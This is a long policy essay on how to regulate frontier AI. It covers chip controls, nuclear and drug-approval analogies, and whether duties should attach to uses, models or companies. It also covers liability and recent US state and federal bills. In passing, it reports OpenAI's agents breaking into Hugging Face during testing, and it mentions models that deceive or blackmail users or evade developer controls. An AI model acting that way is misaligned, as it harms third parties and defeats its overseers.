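The main reply is that regulators can control advanced chips as they control plutonium. Scharre (2024), in *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think*, writes that companies train the most advanced models on tens of thousands of specialised chips. Only Taiwan makes those chips, using technology from Japan, the Netherlands and the United States, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Under Scharre's proposal, only authorised computing companies could buy such chips in large numbers,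 and only licensed AI companies could use them to train the most capable models. Countries could buy the chips only if they tracked them and knew who was using them.

CNAS (2025), the Washington think tank where Scharre works, wrote that smuggling had given China illegal access to advanced chips despite chip controls, and that Chinese investment could eventually create a supply chain beyond American control. Companies can also remotely use chips located in another country, which the Commerce Department addressed in an interim rule on 16 November 2026, according to CNAS. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the logic of controlling a chokepoint applies less and less well to AI as the technology advances.

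Unlike a plutonium limit, which depends on the physics of a bomb, a chip limit also goes out of date as developers keep finding ways to train models with less computing. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year (an invented rate). An ability that first took 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 1047, would take about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years and about 3.7 × 10^24 after three, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

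AI Frontiers accepts that export controls can buy time before competitors catch up, which seems the most defensible case for chip licensing. But the licensing applies mainly to training. Scharre acknowledges that anyone can modify a published model and remove its guardrails. He suggests giving trusted researchers access through a national cloud service instead, which would amount to hosting the model. His scheme would do little about an extortionist running a model that is already public.

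### When a nuclear-style structure would fit

In the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He concludes that a nuclear-style international structure may suit AI that poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that can be monitored and controlled.

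Training a frontier model meets the last two conditions fairly well, because it needs a large data centre full of scarce chips. Running a downloaded model usually meets neither. A model can therefore fit the nuclear pattern during training but no longer fit it once its developer publishes the weights.

US export controls on encryption products didn't stop the spread of knowledge about the algorithms or of open-source software that used them. The controls' legal basis was also doubtful under American free-speech law. Vermeer treats this history as a warning and advises policymakers to be wary of any system that depends heavily on controlling non-physical things such as software or model weights.

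For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, he suggests looking at genetic engineering, where scientists themselves set many of the limits. In the 1970s they voluntarily stopped certain experiments until they understood the risks. About 140 people, including scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on conditions for resuming the experiments. Universities and companies both observed the pause. In 2018, however, a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genomes, in breach of Chinese rules, and other researchers had known about his work and not stopped it. Norms work best in a small community whose members depend on each other's good opinion, which doesn't describe the people who download open models.

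The nuclear record also shows that controls can be worth having even if some countries get around them. President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer counts ten that have ever acquired them, including South Africa, which dismantled its arsenal. But the first American policy, a national monopoly on the technology, failed when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Vermeer thinks trying to be the sole owner of frontier AI could prove just as unrealistic.

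De La Bruyère (2025) credits the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 with letting private companies commercialise nuclear technology under a single federal regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission is a less encouraging example than this suggests, because it had to promote the industry as well as regulate it. Congress split it up in 1974, largely because of the conflict between these roles.

### What approval regulation assumes

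Some proposals for regulating AI are modeled on the rules for medicines instead. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines "approval regulation", in which a regulator requires a company to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may take a further step, such as selling it.

The FDA's testing rules and its veto over new drugs strengthen each other. A drug company follows the FDA's testing methods because it can't sell a drug without approval, and it tests more than it otherwise would because the FDA's standard is usually higher than its own. It also wants a good reputation with the agency, since much of its future profit depends on drugs the FDA hasn't yet reviewed.

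Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug approval works because of several conditions. A molecule is a clearly defined product, and drug developers are few enough for regulators to monitor. Insurers and doctors make it hard to sell an unapproved medicine unnoticed. Regulators also know where to look for most of the danger. For example, many drugs strain the liver, and decades of research have produced good ways to measure the damage.

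They find that frontier AI doesn't yet meet these conditions. They think the biggest obstacles are the difficulty of enforcing the rules and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. But they say their analysis is not an "impossibility result", because policy or changes in the industry could create these conditions.

AI Frontiers recommends the FDA and the UN agencies for aviation and telecommunications as better models than non-proliferation. That may be right for AI in medical devices and other defined products, but an FDA-style agency reviewing a general-purpose model would first have to decide what it was approving.

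### No fixed operating conditions

An aircraft's approval comes with limits on its weight, speed and altitude, and a drone operator's risk assessment describes a particular flight. But a chatbot may help one user with a contract and another with a power station's software. Carpenter and Ezell note that there is no clear measure of the risk from such general systems. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) also argues that AI lacks an equivalent of the hazard categories that determine which safeguards a nuclear facility needs.

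A deployer can often create the missing conditions. A hospital could use a model only to summarise discharge notes, fix its version and instructions, and have a doctor check each summary. An assessor could then test the system on old notes that doctors had already summarised. Anthropic sets similar boundaries when it approves a testing firm to work only on its own systems.

This solution depends on a deployer that accepts the limits, and a chatbot open to the public has no such deployer. Chlorine is a closer comparison for such a chatbot, because it also has a huge range of ordinary uses. A rule about purpose did little to prevent the chlorine attacks in Syria, and a similar rule for chatbots would probably have the same weakness.

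### A short record of failures

Aviation regulators have more than a century of accidents to learn from. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that AI regulators can list everything that might go wrong, let alone assign a probability to each failure. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, tends to find problems that people have already imagined. Financial regulators had the same trouble before the 2008 crisis, when stress tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

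A clean record is also limited evidence of safety. If something hasn't happened in n independent trials, its probability per trial, p, could still be as high as about 3/n at 95 percent confidence, which comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. So a drone operator would need about three million flight hours without a death to demonstrate EASA's target of one death per million hours.

The formula is valid only if future conversations resemble past ones, but attackers deliberately look for requests that nobody has tried. AI is therefore not necessarily easier to test than drones, even though a popular chatbot can get through three million conversations very quickly.

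The best reply is that every regime started with a short record. In 1906 the US government gained the power to inspect medicines on sale and remove them, but it began reviewing them before sale only in the 1930s and didn't require companies to prove that a drug worked until 1962. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that lighter rules for AI, such as registration and incident reporting, could similarly help regulators learn what to measure. Reports of near misses would help too, as they do in aviation.

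They also recognize that learning this way is flawed because the worst outcomes may be hard to recover from. Gradual learning suits fraud and biased hiring, where each case does limited harm and there are many cases to study. It is a poor approach to biological weapons because the first failure could be catastrophic, so regulators have to act on tests and expert judgement before there are cases to study.

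Approval also doesn't guarantee that a company will keep studying its product. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies.

### A product that keeps changing

Boeing's late changes to MCAS left its safety assessment out of date, even though aviation is a slow-moving industry. Language models change much faster, and customers can also modify them by retraining them or connecting them to new software tools. Either step can change how dangerous a model is. Carpenter and Ezell warn that a regulator might approve the original model and never see the modified one.

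Constant change also makes evidence harder to combine. Researchers can pool data from thousands of patients who took the same molecule, but they may learn little about one version of a model from an incident involving the previous version. A regulator would have to define how much change makes a model new. Panda (2026) draws a similar lesson for AI from nuclear verification in *Trust, but P(verify)*, calling definitions and mechanics "really annoying (and critical)".

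For hosted models, central control makes up for much of this. The provider can record each version, keep one unchanged for a hospital, and withdraw one that behaves badly. It can also correct the model for all users at once. Anthropic added a new classifier to Fable 5 in less than three weeks, while the American grounding of the 737 MAX lasted 20 months. That speed doesn't prove quality, and aircraft software needs far more testing. A regulator could also adopt the FDA's system of approving planned changes in advance.

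The timing of approval is a more serious problem. A failed drug can usually sit harmlessly on a shelf, but an unreleased model can do harm during testing, as Hugging Face discovered, or be stolen. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs, or for the data centres where developers train and store regulated models. Either would bring the system closer to nuclear law, which requires permission before construction.

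### Spread through ordinary commerce

In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on the security site War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) argues that verification is harder when inspectors can't easily tell harmful equipment from harmless, or when the equipment is part of ordinary industry. A nuclear reactor is hard to mistake for anything else, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may contain trade secrets. This is one reason the Biological Weapons Convention has no standing inspection system, though disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls also contributed.

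Daley places frontier computing between nuclear and biological technology. A cluster of thousands of advanced chips is a large physical installation, so inspectors could probably find it. They would learn little about its purpose from finding it, because the same chips can serve a bank's chatbot or a weapons programme.

A company that loses access to one language model can download another the same day, whereas a country that can't buy reactor fuel from one supplier may have few alternatives. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, reports that Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Qwen, an open Chinese model. It warns that barring foreigners from American models would push more countries to do the same.

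Other controlled goods, including hydrogen peroxide and industrial pumps, also spread through ordinary commerce. Governments responded by making sellers check their customers and report suspicious orders. The provider of a hosted model can do the same and, unlike a shop or the developer of an open model, can continue to monitor how customers use the product.

Existing institutions don't fill the gap. A March 2026 OPCW report on AI and chemical weapons noted that AI tools help researchers find ways to make chemicals faster and with less expertise. But Tech Policy Press's *The world has arms control regimes but AI companies are not answering* points out that the OPCW can't compel an AI company to hand over its evaluations. Member states would have to require this through their own laws.

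### Restraint between rival governments

National rules on developers may not last if each government fears that its rival is racing ahead. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, Just Security, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI development is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), argues that limits on developing and deploying frontier AI can be verifiable, reportable and independently auditable.

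The second argument matters more, because an agreement that benefits both sides can still collapse if either can cheat in secret. Suppose a year of mutual restraint is worth 3 points to each government and a year of open racing is worth 1. A year of secret development while the rival holds back is worth 5, and the rival starts racing once it finds out. (The numbers are invented.)

Over three years, a government that complies gets 9 points. If its rival would detect cheating after one year, cheating yields 5 + 1 + 1, or 7 points, so complying is better. If detection takes two years, cheating yields 5 + 5 + 1, or 11 points, so cheating is better. Faster detection can therefore make it worthwhile to comply with the same agreement, unless a single year's lead is enough to win outright.

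Agreeing on inspections can be harder than agreeing on the goal. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the whole approach. They call it a category error to treat AI as a type of weapon that inspectors can count and cap. They also argue that restraint would favor China, which is behind in several critical areas and would gain by slowing others down while it tried to speed up.

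Their first objection is sound against any plan that treats models like warheads, but it is weaker against audits of how a company trains, tests and protects its models. The NRC's resident inspectors do similar work at power plants, and it doesn't involve counting weapons. The second objection is harder to answer, because a country that is behind has more to gain from a pause, particularly one it can evade. On balance, Martin and Kelly's case is more convincing for large training runs, which need data centres that are hard to hide, than for the use of models afterwards.

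### What carries over

| Component | Hosted models | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting of users | Transfers | Works only if a host runs the model |
| Duties and records for deployers | Transfer | Work for organisations that a regulator can identify |
| Incident reports | Transfer | Depend on hosts, known deployers and victims |
| Suspension of access | Transfers | No equivalent |
| Approval of a design | Needs a substitute, such as tests of dangerous abilities and of each high-risk deployment | Tests before release, with no recall afterwards |
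| Accounting for material | Needs a substitute, such as tracking chips and protecting the weights | No equivalent after release |
| Types-and-quantities test | Needs a substitute, such as linking accounts and checking a client's consent | No equivalent for private use |

The components that transfer to hosted models mostly deal with identifiable people and organisations. Companies already run some of them, but without the outside checks that support the older regimes. A regulator could copy one of those checks at little cost by applying for verified access through fictitious companies, as the GAO did with nuclear licences, and publishing how many were approved.

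Aviation regulators oversee an aircraft throughout its life, but oversight of an open-weight model has to rely on testing before release. A developer could reduce that reliance by first offering the model through its own servers for some months and publishing the weights only if the incident reports were reassuring. Those reports would cover only the model with its safeguards in place, so before publishing the weights, the developer would also need to retrain a copy to stop refusing dangerous requests, as an attacker would, and test what that copy could do.

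## Whether duties should attach to the use, the model or the company

Any legal duty to test a model before its weights become public must fall on the developer, because the model has no outside users yet. An employer, though, is better placed than the developer to check whether a chatbot ranks job applicants fairly. Few people in this debate therefore want every rule to attach to the same thing. They disagree about whether most duties should attach to the use, the model or the company, and legislators in three states and in Congress have begun to choose.

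### The case for regulating uses

Perault's main evidence is the regulation of the internet, where he argues that lawmakers regulated the websites and browsers people used and left the underlying protocols alone. People could build on the protocols without permission but were still liable if they used them to break the law. He supports new laws only where there is evidence of a risk and the benefits exceed the costs, including harm to competition. The firm that published his article, a16z, invests in AI start-ups, which would gain from lighter rules on developers.

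Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, warns that requiring models to be safe could concentrate power. He compares a model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will never be used for harm. A regulator who insisted on that guarantee would have to deny the public full access to the model and allow only a narrow service such as ChatGPT. The few people with full access, mostly inside large companies, would then have a huge advantage, and others would try to gain access through bribery or theft. Howard thinks this imbalance could do more damage than the misuse the restriction was meant to prevent.

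He would impose some duties before any harm occurs. Organisations would have to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and some of these connections would require safety checks and audits in advance. *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use* (IEEE Spectrum, February 2026) similarly proposes tiers of obligations that depend on the use. A tiered law could impose many obligations on a hospital that calculates doses with a chatbot and almost none on a company that drafts emails with one.

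OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was still testing them, which seems to weaken one step in Howard's 2023 argument. He wrote that models can't cause harm without being used, so developing one can't be a harmful activity. The first claim is true only if "use" includes a developer's own experiments, and a use-based law would then have to apply inside the laboratory.

### The case for approving models

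Supporters of rules on models first argue that uses are hard to list. A witness before Canada's parliament, quoted on openparliament.ca, said that nobody could count all the uses of a system like ChatGPT, which might be applied to health care one day and space exploration the next. He compared regulating them one at a time to a losing game of whac-a-mole, at least for the most extreme risks.

The best-known version of this case is *Frontier AI Regulation*, the 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues that Howard was answering. It describes three problems. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes after release. Developers struggle to stop people from misusing a model once it is available. Models also spread quickly, through publication, theft or imitation. The paper proposes safety standards, registration and reporting, and enforcement that might include licences. Some supporters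 would also require approval before training, because of the risk of theft.

The value of approval before release depends on the agency that grants it. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules that included a pre-release check. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) replied that the check would have real force only if CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The blueprint relied on private assessors, most of whom don't exist yet. Because there are only about five frontier companies to assess, the institute thought the government might do the job faster and more independently itself.

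An essay in Fortune (2026) argues against any one-off certification of AI agents because a regulator would have to anticipate every setting an agent might work in and every tool it might use, including tools not yet invented. It argues instead for continuous evaluation under a safety management system like those airlines have. This argument is strong against certifying a model as safe in general but weaker against testing for a few severe abilities, such as helping someone make a pathogen, because a regulator can refuse release after a bad result without claiming that a good result proves safety.

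### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan agree that frontier developers need special rules, but they think a model is the wrong thing to define in a statute. Their main example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. OpenAI had trained it to reason at length before answering, and it did better with more computing power for each answer, which a threshold based on training compute leaves out. The much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 training operations in California's SB 1047.

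Training compute is also hard to count. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, or restart a failed run from an earlier checkpoint. Legislators would have to decide whether that compute counts, and two states with the same threshold could decide differently. A law triggered by a model's dangerous abilities would avoid this problem but would give developers a reason not to test for those abilities.

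Some risks don't come from any single model. A spy could steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee could sabotage a company's safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with two models: a very capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weak model that has that knowledge. Together they could be more dangerous than either alone, and testing each model separately might miss this.

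If duties attached to the company, the developer would report at regular intervals on new abilities and precautions across every model it was training, storing or running, and would report major decisions in between. Nobody would have to decide how much retraining makes a model "new", which is a problem in approval schemes.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that a developer could divide its research spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. But American courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and with five to ten frontier firms in the country, the trick would be obvious. The second, more serious objection is that rules for large developers won't help if dangerous abilities spread to small companies and downloadable models. For risks from systems behind the frontier, they admit that "we do not have any very good answer".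 They mention possible strict rules on using and possessing powerful models, but worry about personal liberty and doubt that the rules would work without close cooperation between countries.

### Who can prevent a harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should often make the "cheapest cost avoider" pay for an accident, meaning whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Applied to AI, this principle would make different parties pay for different harms.

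| Harm | Who can usually prevent it most cheaply | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Biased ranking of job applicants | Employer | It has all the applications and decides how much the ranking matters |
| Fake intimate images from a hosted service | Provider | One filter covers every customer |
| A model that deceives or blackmails its user | Developer | The cause lies in training, which users can't examine |
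| Theft of a model's weights | Developer | It controls the servers and the staff |
| A cyberattack with a downloaded model | The organisation under attack | The developer has no control after publication |

Perault's comparison with a hammer fits the last row best. A hammer's maker has no contact with the hammer after selling it and can do little to prevent an assault with it. The provider of a hosted model handles every request and can refuse some, so it is more like a shop that sells ingredients for explosives.

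The case in the third row is the hardest for use-based rules. As Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, it makes little sense to put the duty on the user when the model might defraud that user. A bank could test an AI agent before giving it access to payments, but it couldn't easily find a tendency that the developer's staff had missed.

### Whether criminals obey rules on use

A duty on users to write impact assessments won't restrain extortionists, because they will ignore it. Licence terms on open models have the same weakness, and Tech Policy Press calls them meaningless against states, militaries and scammers who already operate outside the law.

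Perault would enforce existing law against offenders, whatever tool they used. Criminal law can work without offenders' cooperation, because it punishes those who are caught and deters some of the others. But deterrence depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose an extortionist expects to make $500,000 and the police convict one such offender in 100. If he thinks only about money, he will go ahead unless the punishment is as bad as losing $50 million. Real offenders don't calculate so neatly, but low conviction rates are a serious problem when the attacker lives in a country that won't extradite. More training for prosecutors, which Perault supports, would help only a little in those cases.

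Use-based rules can still work through people who obey the law. A provider that must check its customers can stop some criminals who would ignore the same rule themselves. Such checks can't stop an attacker who downloads a model and runs it at home.

Rules on models have an advantage against criminals, who usually need a model that a law-abiding company trained. If the company has to withhold the weights or remove a dangerous ability, criminals can't use what it never released. However, an American statute doesn't bind a developer in China that publishes a model for anyone to download. A model rule therefore works best while the dangerous ability exists only in countries that have adopted the rule, and it may delay misuse by months or years rather than prevent it permanently.

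### Which rules burden more firms

Ball and Ramakrishnan use Texas's HB 1709, an abandoned bill on decisions that affect access to jobs, loans and other services, to dispute the common assumption that rules on use are less burdensome. The bill's definition of a decision could have covered small steps towards the final one. A business might have needed a risk plan and an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media, because the site's algorithm would help decide who saw the advertisement. It might also have needed them to draft the job description with a language model.

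Their example features a small business, which the bill would have exempted, but a larger employer would have faced the same problem. They also expect such rules to push decisions about AI up to senior managers, whereas new technologies usually spread through experiments by ordinary staff. *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, from Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, similarly endorses another writer's view that regulating only by use often produces a much broader law.

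A law's scope can affect its total cost more than whether its duties attach to models or to uses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model law costs each of ten developers $20 million a year, while a use law costs each of 50,000 employers $10,000. The model law would cost $200 million a year in total and the use law $500 million. If legislators narrowed the use law to tools that rank or reject applicants, and only 5,000 employers had such tools, it would cost $50 million.

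Both sides tend to compare a burdensome version of the other's approach with a light version of their own. Perault contrasts complex rules on models with enforcing existing law, which adds no paperwork. Ball and Ramakrishnan contrast HB 1709 with a framework that might require only disclosure. They are right that use-based rules can be very burdensome, but HB 1709 is as much an example of loose drafting as of use-based regulation.

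### Whether licences protect incumbents

Howard argues that a licensing board would make newcomers ask permission before building a model as good as the existing ones, and that established companies would have a strong incentive to influence the board. These companies already have an advantage because they can use their best models to build the next ones.

A safety review that cost $5 million would take half the budget of a start-up with $10 million but only 0.5 percent of a $1 billion budget. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold would solve part of this problem by exempting the start-up. Any company close to the frontier already spends hundreds of millions of dollars, so the price of a review probably wouldn't keep it from competing.

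Discretion is the larger danger, because a regulator that can refuse permission can also delay a newcomer or accept an argument from a company it knows well. The unpublished federal framework for voluntary reviews already favours the companies that have seen it. Public criteria, fixed deadlines and an appeal would reduce this advantage, though large companies would still have more lawyers.

A large developer's support for a bill is little evidence of whether the bill is good, because the developer can gain from a strict licence that keeps out rivals or from a weak law that forestalls a stronger one. In 2023 OpenAI called for licensing of powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. But in October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim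 (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the main bill then in Congress and wrote that it arguably made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. He thought Anthropic's business interests had won.

### Whether free-speech law bars licensing

Opponents of model licensing also rely on the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that forbid people to publish something without official permission. If model weights count as speech, requiring a licence to publish them looks like a prior restraint.

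The closest precedents concern encryption. Daniel Bernstein, who had wanted to publish an encryption program as a graduate student, challenged export rules that required him to get a licence. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for him, holding that source code can be expression and that the licensing scheme gave officials too much discretion. The court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new decision. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code.

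These cases don't settle the matter for AI. Programmers read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody can read a model's billions of parameters that way. Code's protection as speech also has limits. In 2001 another appeals court, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. A government defending a rule on dangerous models would make the same argument.

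In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, that a Character.AI chatbot's output was speech. If courts later decide that chatbot output is speech, even a licence requirement for offering a hosted model could be open to challenge.

A court might restrain publication if the danger is grave enough. In 1979 a judge temporarily barred a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, because the possible harm was nuclear war. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, which made the restraint pointless.

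Disclosure rules carry some legal risk too. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A rule requiring reports on cyber tests or stolen model weights should be easier to defend, because those reports are more factual than opinions about hate speech.

The First Amendment probably doesn't bar every form of licensing. Duties to secure weights or report accidents restrict little speech. Requiring a licence to publish weights is the most open to challenge, but the requirement would be much more likely to survive if it had narrow criteria, a quick decision and prompt court review, safeguards that the Supreme Court required for film censorship in 1965. The June 2026 orders on Anthropic's models had none of these safeguards, although they restricted access to a service,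 not the publication of weights.

### Harms too severe to address afterwards

Punishment after the fact suits harms that happen often and that somebody can afford to repair, but it works badly for an engineered epidemic. If a company worth $50 billion causes $1 trillion in damage, it can pay at most 5 percent of the cost, which makes it what lawyers call judgment-proof. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives it far too little reason to be as careful as the danger warrants.

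In reply, Howard proposes protecting the targets. He argues that if advanced AI can find a way to cause harm through a chemical laboratory or a machine that prints DNA, it can also help defenders find the weakness first. Securing all the DNA printers would be a big job, but smaller and less intrusive than controlling the world's computers.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think changes in people and organisations will determine how fast AI affects society. If they are right, there may be time to strengthen hospitals, banks and power companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan also support massive investment in protecting infrastructure if dangerous abilities spread widely.

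Resilience protects even against misuse of open models, foreign models and models that nobody has examined. But its speed depends on the threat. A company can install a software patch in a day, while developing, testing and distributing a vaccine takes months at best, and a novel virus could kill many people in that time. Resilience is therefore a good reason for lighter rules on models where the concern is cyberattacks that patches can stop, but not for skipping tests of whether models can help with biological weapons.

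### Making one party pay

Liability gives companies a reason to be careful without telling them exactly what to do. But when several companies contribute to an AI system, victims may struggle to show whose mistake hurt them. Some proposals would therefore concentrate liability on one party, as nuclear law does with a reactor's operator.

Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) applies the liability rules for nuclear power directly to AI. The developer of a frontier model would be the only party liable for a catastrophe the model caused, even if the developer had not been careless. Its liability would be capped, and it would have to buy insurance. Victims would know whom to sue, and insurers would have a reason to inspect developers. But insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on, and deployers would have less reason to be careful because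 they would not be liable.

Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed nearly the reverse in her 2025 RISE Act. Doctors, lawyers and other professionals would remain responsible when they used an AI product in their work, and the developer would be protected from many civil claims if it published specified information about the model. This makes sense when a professional can check the answer, as a lawyer can look up a case. It is less fair to a doctor who relies on a model's reading of thousands of records that no person could review.

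In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil suggests that courts deal with judgment-proof companies by adding punitive damages after a smaller accident, to cover the much larger disaster the company had risked. If the same conduct had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage would be $100 million, and the court could make the company pay roughly that much while it was still solvent. The probability would be difficult to establish because a jury would have to rely on experts who disagree widely.

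According to the Institute for Security and Technology, liability is the part of OpenAI's blueprint that would give the other duties consequences. OpenAI accepted liability for severe harms without blanket protection for developers, but stated this only as a principle. Courts would still need to know what counts as a severe harm and how careful a developer has to be.

### What the states require

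After the fight over SB 1047, state legislators moved from liability towards disclosure. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the three most significant bills of the following session, in California, New York and Michigan, would all make large developers publish their plans for assessing and reducing risk. California's became law as SB 53 and New York's as the RAISE Act. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026.

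SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It puts its heaviest duties on those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

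A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act allows 72 hours. That act and Illinois's law both take effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), Illinois's law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

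California's trigger combines a property of the model with the company's revenue, and most of the resulting duties concern the company. This is close to the hybrid that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe as a sensible intermediate step. However, a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing would escape the heaviest duties. A test based on research spending would catch it.

The definition of an incident leaves another gap. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says the state laws generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or lost property, although they also cover a model that uses deception to evade its developer's controls. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so a lawyer's description of the agents' behaviour could determine whether a similar event must be reported. Aviation regulators learned a great deal from near misses, and AI regulators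 will miss similar evidence if the definition leaves most near misses out.

The penalties are modest. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company it classes as large. New York has the same limit for a first violation.

None of these three laws imposes duties on users. Employers and banks are subject to separate state laws on consequential decisions, and users who commit crimes are subject to ordinary criminal law.

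*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a report that Governor Newsom commissioned and released on 18 November. The report recommends giving California the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors on their own, and to order emergency shutdowns. It also proposes independent monitors in AI companies. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with legislators on the recommendations starting in January.

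### From one federal draft to three bills

Federal legislators at first tried to replace the state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper (2026) warned that it could override all three state laws on frontier developers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed, but thought the override would make it do more harm than good.

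According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the draft covered only developers with revenue above $50 million, while the state laws put some duties on smaller ones. The draft also defined an incident differently. Its definition didn't require actual harm, so it would cover more near misses, but it left out models that deceive their developers. Neither definition is clearly better, and a good law would combine them.

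In July the two representatives and several colleagues introduced a narrower bill. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presents it as a national framework for developing and deploying advanced AI (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Ripon Advance reports that developers' duties under the bill, including risk frameworks, audits and incident reports, would depend on their size (*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the bill would override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but generally let states regulate how people deploy and use AI.

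That division makes sense because a developer releases the same model in every state, so fifty different audits would be wasteful, while states already regulate doctors, insurers and landlords. But the override would have stopped states from improving on a weak federal rule, and Trahan dropped it when she outlined a revised bill in November. Obernolte hasn't formally joined the revised bill.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that existed by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

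| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | A Democrat | A Democrat | Two Democrats and a Republican |
| Rule for developers | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval before releasing an advanced model | Government safety standards and incident reports |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
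| When testing must happen | Set by the evaluation regime | Before release | Before internal or external deployment |

All three put their main duties on developers. A hospital or a law firm would notice them mostly through delayed or withdrawn models.

### How the three bills differ

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on 3 December in a news release carried by Targeted News Service, is the clearest example of model-based oversight. Hashim and colleagues write that it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. A statute could at least supply what the June orders lacked, such as criteria and an appeal. It would help most with open weights, which nobody can recall after release. But approval before release wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which involved an unreleased model.

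The SAFE AI Act would cover that case, because its tests would apply before a company used a model internally. Its evaluators would resemble the inspectors the NRC stations at nuclear plants. They could watch how a company trained and protected its models, but they might grow too close to its staff. The bill would make developers liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position could sue the developer, while an extortionist who deliberately directed an attack would remain responsible for it. This division is sensible because the developer is usually the only party that can prevent an action nobody asked for.

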